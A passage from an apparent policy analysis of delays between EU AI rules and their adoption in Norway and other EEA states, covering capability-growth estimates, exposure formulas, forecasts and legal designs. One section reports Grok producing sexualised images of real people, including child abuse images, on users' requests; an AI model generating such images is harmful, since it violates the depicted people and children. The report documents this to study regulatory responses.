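China's share of sales rose steeply at both ASML and Lam in the same quarter. If the gap between American and Dutch law had been the main cause, China's share of Lam's sales should have risen much less. Stockpiling also fits poorly with what happened after the window closed, because buyers who bring purchases forward to beat a deadline should buy less afterwards. China's share of ASML's sales was instead higher in early 2024 than at any time in 2023. Chinese buyers may have feared further restrictions on every supplier, which would explain why they kept buying from both companies. They would then have been responding more to expected rules in general than to a gap between allies.

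The comparison is limited because Lam makes different machines, for etching and coating wafers, and because China's share of sales can rise simply when sales to other countries fall. The most important number is how many machines Chinese factories received that they could not have bought if all three countries had acted on the same day. The quarterly figures don't separate those machines from the ones that stayed legal. A few dozen of them could make a real difference to advanced production while barely changing total sales.

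### Why AI deployers have less reason to rush

A chip factory that receives a machine on 31 August can still use it after controls begin on 1 September, so factories have a reason to buy more as the deadline approaches. The machine is a lasting asset, although later controls can restrict the spare parts and maintenance it will need.

A surge of AI deployment just before a compliance date seems much less likely than a surge of machine purchases. An employer that uses emotion-recognition software, for example, benefits from it day by day. When a ban starts, the employer has to stop, and heavy use the month before does not help. The gap still harms the workers, roughly in proportion to how long it lasts.

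Some uses of AI resemble the machines more closely. The AI Act's exemption for existing high-risk systems gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline. A downloaded model stays on its owner's computer. A company could also build a facial recognition database from images on the internet, which the AI Act bans, and still have it when its own country adopted a similar ban. Privacy law might require the company to delete the images, but someone would first have to find them.

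### Grok and the undressed photographs

The clearest recent example of a company varying an AI product by national law involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, many users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the number of child abuse images as at least 23,000.

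No country needed a new AI law to respond. The table counts days from 25 December, the start of the period AI Forensics studied.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Action | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | United Kingdom | Regulator demands an explanation from X | 11 |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Governments block Grok | 16–17 |
| 12 January | United Kingdom | Regulator opens a formal investigation | 18 |
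| 26 January | EU | Commission opens a formal investigation | 32 |
| 7 May | EU | Legislators agree on a new ban | 133 |
| 2 December | EU | The ban begins to apply | 342 |

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). A block takes effect immediately but also stops every harmless use of the chatbot.

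Britain relied on its Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it. The regulator, Ofcom, gave X four days to explain itself and opened an investigation three days after the deadline (Ofcom, 2026). The law allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases, a court can also order internet providers to block a site.

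Ofcom stressed that the Online Safety Act protects people in Britain and does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see. It said platforms have ways to protect users in Britain without restricting users elsewhere, which is the kind of national split that the Brussels effect is supposed to make too expensive.

X announced such a split on 14 January. DW quotes a statement from X's safety team that Grok would stop editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing. X would block users from generating such images only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", based on their location. It is less clear whether the editing limit applied worldwide. X said it covered all users, including paying ones, but Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, described it as also depending on local law.

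At least for image generation, what residents could do with the product depended on their country's law. Switching a function off by location was evidently practical enough for X to keep two versions. Under such a policy, a missing rule in Norway could directly affect what people there could generate, although the statement did not list the countries where X considered the images illegal.

Pressure also had effects that did not depend on any one country's law. By 13–14 January, images of people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10 percent of AI Forensics' sample, so most of the fall came before X announced its new policy. But the safeguards were mainly on X, and Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images, including full nudity. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that the tool had kept operating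 in the United States with limited government intervention.

The EU acted two weeks after Britain. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before it deployed Grok's functions in the EU. The Digital Services Act was not part of the EEA Agreement, so the inquiry did not formally cover risks to people in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. People there would still benefit if X responded by changing Grok everywhere.

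### The ban that followed

The EU's Digital Services Act already covered much of Grok's conduct on X. It requires the largest platforms to report each year on the risks they create. X did not list Grok as a risk in any of its three reports, and in one it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached an outcome more than ten months after opening its investigation. Vergnolle thinks that vigorously enforcing existing duties might do more good than adding new ones.

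Supporters of a ban saw a gap in the law itself. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes and that the Omnibus offered a chance to fill it. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, before the scandal, to simplify the AI Act. Using a bill already under negotiation probably saved much time. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced the political agreement on 7 May.

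McNamara has the better argument about small, specialised sites. The Digital Services Act's duties on systemic risk apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and nudifier sites are much smaller. Vergnolle's criticism is much stronger for X, which is large enough for those duties to apply.

The ban covers only realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. It does not cover partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so it would not cover many of the bikini images that made Grok notorious. X's own location block was broader in this respect, because it also covered bikinis and underwear.

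Whether the ban applies to a general-purpose system depends on the system's safeguards. The EU lists possible measures in the preamble, including removing harmful material from training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider does not break the law merely because one determined user defeats its filter. Once it learns of the weakness, however, it must correct it as far as is reasonable.

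The EU's ban on AI "nudification" had little visible effect on its first day. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten leading nudifier sites still available in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. The tenth, which appeared to have gone offline, was subject to Estonian law. The Commission had sent Apple, Google and Meta formal questions about how they were stopping the spread of such tools.

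One afternoon is too short to test any law, and some countries are not yet set up to enforce the ban. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it. So far, people in Norway and the EU can reach almost the same set of leading sites, despite the new legal difference between them.

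That may change once regulators begin to act. According to NewsIreland.EU, the ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than six million from the EU. An operator could therefore block EU visitors and keep about five-sixths of its traffic. Norwegians would lose access only if the operator blocked them too, as OpenAI did when it held back Sora, or if Norwegian authorities acted against the site under existing law.

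## How much AI changes while the gap is open

Norway's AI law, which will implement a regulation the EU adopted in 2024, may take effect in 2028. By then, people in Norway will be using very different AI systems from those of 2024. How different depends on the length of the delay and the pace of AI progress, and estimates vary greatly with how that progress is measured.

### Growth during a delay

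A quantity that doubles every D days grows, over a delay of t days, by a factor of

**2^(t/D)**

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of AI that grows in this way. It gives a model tasks that skilled people have also completed, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the people took. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works alone.

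In November 2026, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The table applies that rate to three delays from Frommelt's records: the average incorporation time of 330 days, the median of 280 days for acts without special institutional requirements, and the median of 904 days for acts with them. It also shows two slower rates. METR's older estimate was seven months, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*, and its fit shortly before the November update was 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

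| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 days | 2.5 times | 4.5 times | 6 times |
| 330 days | 3 times | 6 times | 8 times |
| 904 days | 19 times | 129 times | 300 times |

The forecast of a 300-fold increase is unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, and 300 times that is about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work. METR has no tasks that long to check the forecast against.

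Small errors in D also become large errors in the factor over a long delay, because D is in the exponent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent error matters little over a delay of 330 days, where it gives a factor between 7 and 10 instead of 8, but over 904 days it gives anything from 180 to 570.

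Time horizons grew from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, a roughly 27-fold increase. At the current rate, doubling every 3.6 months, they would have grown 47-fold. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is loose, but the current rate evidently doesn't describe even the last twenty months very well.

### The same progress on another scale

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. From then on, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

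| Delay | Rise at 14 points a year | About the same as the distance between |
|---|---|---|
| 280 days | 11 points | GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) |
| 330 days | 13 points | GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
| 904 days | 35 points | GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 |

If time horizons double every 3.6 months while the index rises by 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about 4.2 points. Over a 330-day delay, time horizons would double three times, an eightfold increase, while the index would rise by about 13 points. The eightfold increase sounds much larger, so a politician could honestly use either figure, depending on whether they wanted the delay to look alarming or minor.

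Scores on the index can't be compared as percentages. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the differences between scores are meaningful. A model that scores 163 is therefore not 9 percent better than GPT-5. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so there is no definite answer to how many times better one model is than another.

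METR's own data support Lewis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

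The pace also differs between kinds of work. Epoch AI found an acceleration mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new tests for AI and considered none of the results useful.

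AI may be further behind still on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio wouldn't affect the growth factors above, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If other workplaces are similar, the doubling time that matters to a Norwegian employer is much longer than 3.6 months. The evidence for this is thin because it covers only four months at one company, though it does concern real work.

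### Estimating exposure

None of these measures counts the people a missing rule leaves unprotected. A simple estimate multiplies three quantities for each month of the window and adds up the results:

**Exposure = sum over the window of H × u × n**

H, the harm rate, is the number of harmful incidents a month that the rule would prevent if nothing else did. The variable u is the share of uses that no other law covers, and n is the share of deployers that do not already comply voluntarily.

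Suppose, using invented numbers, that hiring software unfairly rejects 100 applicants a month in ways the missing rule would prevent. Suppose also that other laws don't cover 40 percent of the uses, and that half of the employers don't already follow the rule. Exposure is then 100 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 applicants a month. A 12-month window leaves 240 people unprotected, and a 24-month window leaves 480.

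If the harm rate grows, the length of the window matters much more. With exposure of 20 a month at the start and a harm rate that doubles every D months, the total over a window of W months is

**Total = 20 × (D / ln 2) × (2^(W/D) − 1)**

where ln 2 is about 0.693.

| Window | Constant harm rate | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
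| 12 months | 240 | 350 | 520 | 940 |
| 24 months | 480 | 1,040 | 2,600 | 10,400 |
| 36 months | 720 | 2,420 | 10,900 | 106,000 |

If the harm rate doubles every six months, five times as much harm accumulates over a two-year window as over a one-year window. Halving u or n only halves the total. A regulator that can apply older law to more uses of AI therefore reduces harm proportionally, while a government that shortens a long window can reduce it more than proportionally.

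The last column shows the problem with putting METR's doubling time straight into the estimate. By the end of the third year, hiring software would be unfairly rejecting more than 100,000 applicants a month, before any allowance for older law or voluntary compliance. That is hard to believe in a country of Norway's size, with a labour force of about three million.

Multiplying u by n also assumes that the two are unrelated. They probably aren't, because an employer that no other law restrains may have less reason to comply voluntarily. If 80 percent of employers in the uncovered group ignored the rule, rather than 50 percent, exposure would be 32 a month instead of 20.

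### Why the final months count most

In the example with a two-year window and a harm rate that doubles every six months, 53 percent of the total falls in the last six months. The first six months contain only 7 percent. The general formula for the share that falls in the last doubling period is

**Share = 0.5 / (1 − 2^(−W/D))**

As the window gets longer, this approaches one half, whatever the doubling time.

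This would make a slip from January 2028 to January 2029 more harmful for Norway than any earlier year of delay. It further weakens the case for counting an EU postponement as progress, because a postponement removes only the first months of the gap, when the least harm occurs.

The last months of a gap account for more harm than earlier ones only if the harm rate is still growing. Once nearly every employer that wants hiring software has it, the number of affected applicants levels off, and the last six months account for no more harm than any other six. Older AI uses such as applicant scoring may be closer to that point than newer ones such as AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A government could therefore reasonably worry more about the end of the gap for newer uses.

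### Whether harm follows capability

Emotion recognition in call centres harms more people when more call centres buy it, which has little to do with whether a model can finish a longer programming task. Task length is much more closely connected to harm in cybersecurity, which METR's tasks include, because a model that can carry out longer attacks can plausibly do more damage.

Better systems can also do less harm each time someone uses them. A more accurate hiring tool would reject fewer suitable applicants, although more employers might then leave decisions to software. Nobody can tell from an index of capability which of these opposing effects is larger.

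Harm can also come in bursts. The surge of undressed images from Grok began in late December 2025 and had mostly subsided by the middle of January. A window that included those three weeks would have mattered far more than one of the same length that missed them. Doubling times don't predict such episodes. A country without a rule risks one for as long as the window stays open, so the window's length matters even if average harm isn't rising.

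For a delay to cause harm, the rule also has to work. Most of the leading "nudifier" sites were still online in the EU on the day its ban began, so Norwegians lost almost nothing that day by not having the ban. In the exposure estimate, H should include only the harm that authorities would prevent in practice, which may be close to zero in the first months of a law.

### The EU's own delay

Norway's wait for these rules began long before the window opened, since the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The table compares the EU's own delay from that date with the further wait in Norway if its law starts on 1 January 2028. The ban on AI that makes sexual images was added later, so the table counts its delay from 25 December 2025, around the start of the Grok scandal.

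| Part of the Act | EU's own delay | Further wait in Norway | Norway's share of the total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 45 months | 35 months | 44% |
| General-purpose models | 51 months | 29 months | 36% |
| Transparency duties | 63 months | 17 months | 21% |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 79 months | 1 month | 1% |
| High-risk AI in products | 87 months | None | 0% |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images | 11 months | 13 months | 54% |

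For everything in the original proposal, the EU's delay is the longer of the two. The difference is greatest for high-risk systems, partly because of the postponement in the Digital Omnibus. The postponement made about 450 million people in the EU wait 16 months longer for protection from stand-alone high-risk systems. The three EEA EFTA states have about six million inhabitants, so even with their 35-month window for the original bans, the postponement is more than thirty times as large, measured in people multiplied by months. The two sets of rules cover different harms, so this isn't a comparison of damage, but it suggests that someone who wants to reduce exposure to AI in Europe should look at the EU's delays before those of the EEA EFTA states.

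The ban in the last row is the exception. The EU wrote it quickly, and the procedure for bringing it to Norway could easily take longer than writing it did. Delay between jurisdictions matters most when the jurisdiction that writes the rule acts fast, which it may have to do more often if AI keeps changing at this pace.

If harm has been growing, counting months also understates the window's share of it, because the window always comes after the source's own delay. For the original bans, Norway's window makes up 44 percent of the total wait, but it would contain 88 percent of the harm if the harm rate doubled every twelve months from April 2021. Epoch AI's scores also rose faster in the later period, though the difference is smaller. The best score rose 17 points, from 126 to 143, between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the start of the EU's bans in February 2025. It rose another 20 points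 in the next sixteen months, while the Norwegian window was open.

### What a country can gain by waiting

A jurisdiction that adopts rules late can avoid the mistakes of earlier adopters. Norwegian companies will probably never face the AI Act's original, stricter duty on staff training, and a state that had promptly copied Colorado's 2024 law would have been left with a law that Colorado itself abandoned.

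The gain can be set against the cost. Suppose that waiting another year lets a country adopt an improved text, which prevents g more incidents a month and remains useful for T months. Waiting is worthwhile if

**g × T > exposure during the extra year**

With the invented numbers above and a constant harm rate, the extra year leaves 240 applicants unprotected. An improvement that protects five more people a month would have to last four years to make up for that. If the harm rate is doubling, the extra year leaves more applicants unprotected, and the improvement may also go out of date sooner.

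This overstates the benefit of waiting, because a country can usually adopt the first version now and the amendment later. Waiting then only avoids a second change to the rules. In the EEA, that second change takes some work, since the amendment needs its own Joint Committee decision and companies have to adapt again. But that work still seems small compared with going a year or more without a ban that the EU has never proposed to remove.

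A country can learn only from rules that another jurisdiction already applies. The EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027, so a government that adopts them in January 2028 will have one month of European experience with them to study. Brazil's legislators can drop a provision that works badly elsewhere, but Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein benefit from such lessons only if the EU drops the provision first.

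### Rules that arrive out of date

Some rules contain numbers that quickly become outdated, such as the training compute thresholds for the largest models. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California, New York and South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times the EU's threshold.

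At that rate, the largest training runs will have grown nearly fiftyfold between August 2025, when the EU's rules for these models began to apply, and January 2028. A threshold that legislators set to cover only a few companies could by then cover many more, including some whose models are well behind the best.

The same threshold can miss capable models, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. In April 2026 Alibaba released a small model, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, that scored 145 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had set the record in March 2025 with about the same score. The "A3B" in the Qwen model's name means it uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, or piece of text, it processes. Training takes six operations per active parameter per token by the usual rule of thumb, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would require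 more than 500 trillion tokens. Developers typically report using tens of trillions, so the model is almost certainly far below the threshold.

Whether that is a flaw depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from abilities that no earlier model had, regulators can leave a small model alone when it only matches last year's best. But a small model that anyone can download may be worse than the large one that came before it if the danger comes from what the model can help someone do. A receiving jurisdiction that copies the threshold years later inherits this problem at a more advanced stage. The window didn't cause the problem, because the same threshold adopted on time would also have been accurate only for a while.

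### Short and long timelines

How much a year of delay matters depends most on how soon AI could transform research and work, and serious forecasters' estimates of that differ by decades.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", has some of the shorter timelines. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that some time in 2027 a leading company will be able to replace its human researchers with AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

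The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much later dates, from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance.

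The two forecasts are of somewhat different things, but definitions can't account for a gap of more than twenty years. Timing explains part of it, because the AI Futures Project's biggest single source of evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared six months after the panel's survey. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding as progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The panel's forecasts already looked slow by then. The panel expected the best time horizon at 80 percent success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

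The shorter forecast is open to doubt too. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The AI Futures Project has also overestimated the pace of AI progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers.

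If progress accelerated, the growth formula would underestimate the increase in time horizons. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so time horizons would increase 64-fold during a 330-day delay instead of eightfold.

If the panel is right, Norway's delay on the AI Act is an ordinary regulatory problem. The experts gave a 25 percent chance of general intelligence by 2039, again assuming that it comes this century, and the gap should have closed a decade before then. The harms from the delay would mostly be familiar ones, such as intrusive monitoring at work, and a slightly later but better law could sometimes be worth the wait.

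If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, AI that outperforms top experts could well exist before the AI Act takes effect in Norway, even if the government meets the January 2028 date. Norway would then be without the Act during the most important months. But adopting it sooner would have a limited effect, because Norwegians mostly use the same models as people in the EU, and the developers already have to follow the EU's rules. Without the Act, Norway would lack the Commission's power to order a dangerous model off the market.

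## Legal designs that shorten the gap or limit its harm

A government can shorten a window by removing one of the steps between the two compliance dates. Most of these steps exist so that somebody can object to the rule, so the faster designs usually give up some democratic control. A government can also accept the delay and protect people in other ways until the rule takes effect.

### Automatic takeover in Northern Ireland

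Northern Ireland left the EU with the rest of the United Kingdom but still follows many EU rules on goods, which avoids border checks on the island of Ireland. An agreement called the Windsor Framework lists the EU laws that apply. When the EU amends or replaces a listed law, the new version applies in Northern Ireland without anyone there adopting it. This arrangement, called dynamic alignment, removes the need for the adaptation texts and parliamentary approvals that take so long in the EEA.

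The Northern Ireland Assembly can object afterwards through the Stormont Brake, a procedure described in the Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Thirty members from at least two parties can ask the UK government to stop a change. The new act must differ significantly from the old one and have a significant, lasting impact on everyday life in Northern Ireland. If the government agrees, it must notify the EU within two months of the EU publishing the act, and the old version stays in force.

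The inquiry concerned the part of the Digital Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026, that amends the EU's Machinery Regulation. The committee opened its inquiry on 6 August, ran a public survey until 16 August, and concluded on 27 August that the amendment met neither condition. The period for using the brake ended on 24 September. No EEA act that needs a statute could go through that quickly, but nobody answered the survey, and the only written response came from the UK's data protection regulator. Perhaps businesses had little to comment on yet, because the amendment mostly requires the Commission to write further rules.

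The brake is hard to use. In November 2026, 34 Assembly members asked the government to stop a reform of EU customs law. In the Northern Ireland Office's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland* (2026), Chris Bryant accepted that they had submitted the request properly and as a last resort, but refused it because it did not meet all the legal criteria. In January 2025, the government had refused an earlier request, over chemical labelling. The Assembly has more control over the arrangement as a whole, because it votes every few years on whether the trade rules should continue. In December 2024, it voted 48 to 36 to keep them for another four years.

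### The AI Act in Northern Ireland

EU laws on new subjects are not taken over automatically, because the UK and the EU must agree to add each one to the list. A British minister cannot agree until the Assembly has passed a motion with support from both unionists and nationalists, unless the circumstances are exceptional or the law would create no new regulatory border with Great Britain.

Most of the AI Act had to take this slower route. The UK Government (2024) said in July 2024 that only the articles amending older product laws could apply automatically. The EU settled its negotiating position in April 2025, but that November a British minister still described the Act's extension to Northern Ireland as a proposal, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026)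 records that the EU and UK adopted a decision on AI that day.

| EU law | Adopted by the EU | Position on 10 November 2026 | Days since EU adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 13 June 2024 | Decision adopted | 880 |
| Ban on products made with forced labour | 27 November 2024 | Decision adopted | 713 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 23 October 2024 | Still undecided | 748 |

The AI Act's 880 days are close to the 904-day median that Frommelt found for EEA acts with special institutional requirements. Three laws are a small sample, but on this evidence Northern Ireland's system is very fast for amendments and no faster than the EEA for new subjects. It should work better for AI from now on, because amendments to listed laws will apply automatically.

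How much of the Act applies in Northern Ireland depends on the wording of the November decision. The draft in *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (Council of the European Union, 2025) would apply the Act only as far as it sets conditions for placing products on the market, or for putting them into service where this affects the free movement of products. It would take effect the day after adoption. If the final decision follows the draft, the original bans began to apply in Northern Ireland after a gap of about 21 months, but perhaps only to sellers. The Act also forbids employers to *use* emotion recognition on their staff, which is hard to describe as a condition for selling a product. A call centre in Belfast might therefore still be allowed to use emotion recognition software, even though nobody may sell it to them. In Oslo the position is roughly the reverse, because older Norwegian law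 restricts the employer but not the seller.

Barry Scannell, an AI lawyer, called the Act's extension "arguably more symbolic than strictly necessary" because companies that want to sell AI in the EU must comply anyway (Irish Legal News, *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*). The Cabinet Office (2026) made a similar prediction about machinery, whose suppliers mostly sell to the EU. Both are probably right about exporters, but the extension matters more for a company whose only customers are in Northern Ireland.

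### Switzerland's slower version

Switzerland and the EU have negotiated a form of dynamic alignment that keeps the Swiss parliament and voters involved. Swissinfo reports that talks began in 2014, failed in 2021 and later resumed. The two sides signed the main agreements on 2 March 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland–EU package agreement signed in Brussels* (2026). The Swiss parliament still has to approve the package, and the Swiss president thinks a referendum is very likely. EU officials told Eunews (2026) that the agreements are "profoundly different" from the EEA because Switzerland chose not to integrate as deeply.

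Switzerland promises to adopt new EU law in certain fields, such as air transport, electricity and food safety, but decides on each act through its normal procedures. If it refuses one, the EU may take proportionate countermeasures, which an arbitration tribunal can review. Both sides can therefore roughly estimate the consequences of a refusal. Under Article 102 of the EEA Agreement, by contrast, the threatened suspension is so severe that the EU rarely uses it.

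Switzerland already follows a similar procedure for Schengen, the agreement on borders and police cooperation. The EU tightened its firearms directive in May 2017 and gave its members until 14 September 2018 to apply most of it. Swiss opponents forced a referendum, voters approved the change in May 2019, and the new rules took effect on 15 August, eleven months after the EU's deadline. That delay is fairly short for a contested law that went to a national vote, though voters knew that a refusal could end Switzerland's membership of Schengen.

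None of the agreements in the package is specifically about AI. The product-testing agreement could bring in rules for AI in machinery or medical devices, but it remains an "equivalence agreement", according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Content of the package Switzerland-EU (Bilaterals III)*. Switzerland would therefore write its own matching rules instead of applying the EU's text directly.

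### Starting before the source law is final

A receiving jurisdiction can save time without giving up any approval by doing the work earlier. Brexit is an extreme example. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein needed an agreement with the UK that mirrored the EU's withdrawal agreement, and Fredriksen recounts that they essentially had to wait for the outcome of the EU's talks. They were able to sign their version on 28 January 2020, four days after the EU and the UK signed theirs, because everyone had accepted in advance that it would follow the EU's text.

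The AI Act offered a similar opportunity to start early. The European Parliament and the Council reached their compromise on 9 December 2023, but the EU did not publish the Act until 12 July 2024, 216 days later. EFTA lets experts start from a preliminary text only for the Commission's detailed measures. If it had also allowed this "early start" for laws passed by the Parliament and the Council, from the day of the political compromise, the three states would have had seven more months to negotiate the adaptation on the AI Office's powers. Such a change would require the Commission to agree to discuss adaptations while its lawyers are still busy with the final text.

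Parliaments can look even further ahead. The Northern Ireland Assembly's researchers check the Commission's plans for the coming year for proposals that may one day apply there. Deb and McManus (2026) did this in *European Commission Work Programme 2027*, within a month of the plans' publication. This takes little work and gives elected members more time to form a view.

Drafting early risks wasted work. Norway sent out its draft AI law in June 2025 and had to return to it after the EU passed the Omnibus. But revising a draft is usually faster than writing a new one, and the slowest steps, such as choosing a regulator and hiring its staff, depend less on the final wording.

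### Incorporating the bans first

The three EEA EFTA states could also divide the AI Act and adopt the least disputed parts while they negotiate the rest. EEA adaptation texts can already exclude particular provisions of an EU law. Similarly, the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee's *Decision No 4/2026* (2026) added the EU's forced-labour law, without one of its articles, to the list of EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland.

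The bans are the obvious candidates for early adoption because their window is the longest. If the three states brought in the bans on 1 July 2027 and the rest of the Act on 1 January 2028, the window would last 29 months instead of 35 for the original bans, and seven months instead of 13 for the ban on AI that makes sexual images. The gain would be much larger if the rest of the Act were delayed by a year or more.

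The supervision problem also affects the bans. National authorities enforce them against employers, schools and small "nudifier" sites, but since the Omnibus, only the AI Office supervises chatbots like Grok, which run on their developer's own model and are built into a very large platform. A first stage could leave such systems out and still cover the employers and schools that the Brussels effect doesn't reach.

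Splitting the Act would require two rounds of approval in each parliament. It would also weaken the pressure to finish, since a government that had already adopted the popular bans could leave the difficult half in discussion for years. The EU might suspect this and insist on the whole Act. An expiry date would reduce some of that suspicion by letting the EU treat the matter as a dispute under Article 102 if the rest of the Act had not followed within, say, two years.

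### A standing formula for EU supervisors

Negotiators could save part of the 624-day difference between Frommelt's two medians if they did not have to design a new arrangement for every EU body with binding powers. Protocol 1 to the EEA Agreement already lists general adaptations that apply to every incorporated act unless a decision provides otherwise, but they cover routine matters, such as how to read references to EU member states. The parties could add a standing clause giving the EFTA Surveillance Authority, for example, ten working days to adopt a decision drafted by an EU body, with appeals to the EFTA Court.

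The arrangement for financial supervision amounts to a formula of this kind. Under it, the crypto-assets regulation came quickly, but the 2019 revision of the financial authorities' own rules took more than six years. A formula settles the drafting but not whether Norway's or Iceland's constitution permits a particular transfer of power, because lawyers judge that by how much power is involved. A formula meant to approve all future transfers in advance would require the Storting and Alþingi to agree to powers nobody had yet described.

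### One start date for everyone

The gap disappears if a rule takes effect on the same day in every jurisdiction. Under the draft text in the European Commission's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom*, on food and plant health, the UK would apply the EU's rules "on the basis of dynamic alignment and simultaneous application". To preserve some control, the British government plans a bill that would give Parliament a say before EU laws apply in the UK (Deb, 2026, *The UK-EU reset and the role of devolution*). The EEA's simplified procedure achieves much the same timing for urgent veterinary rules.

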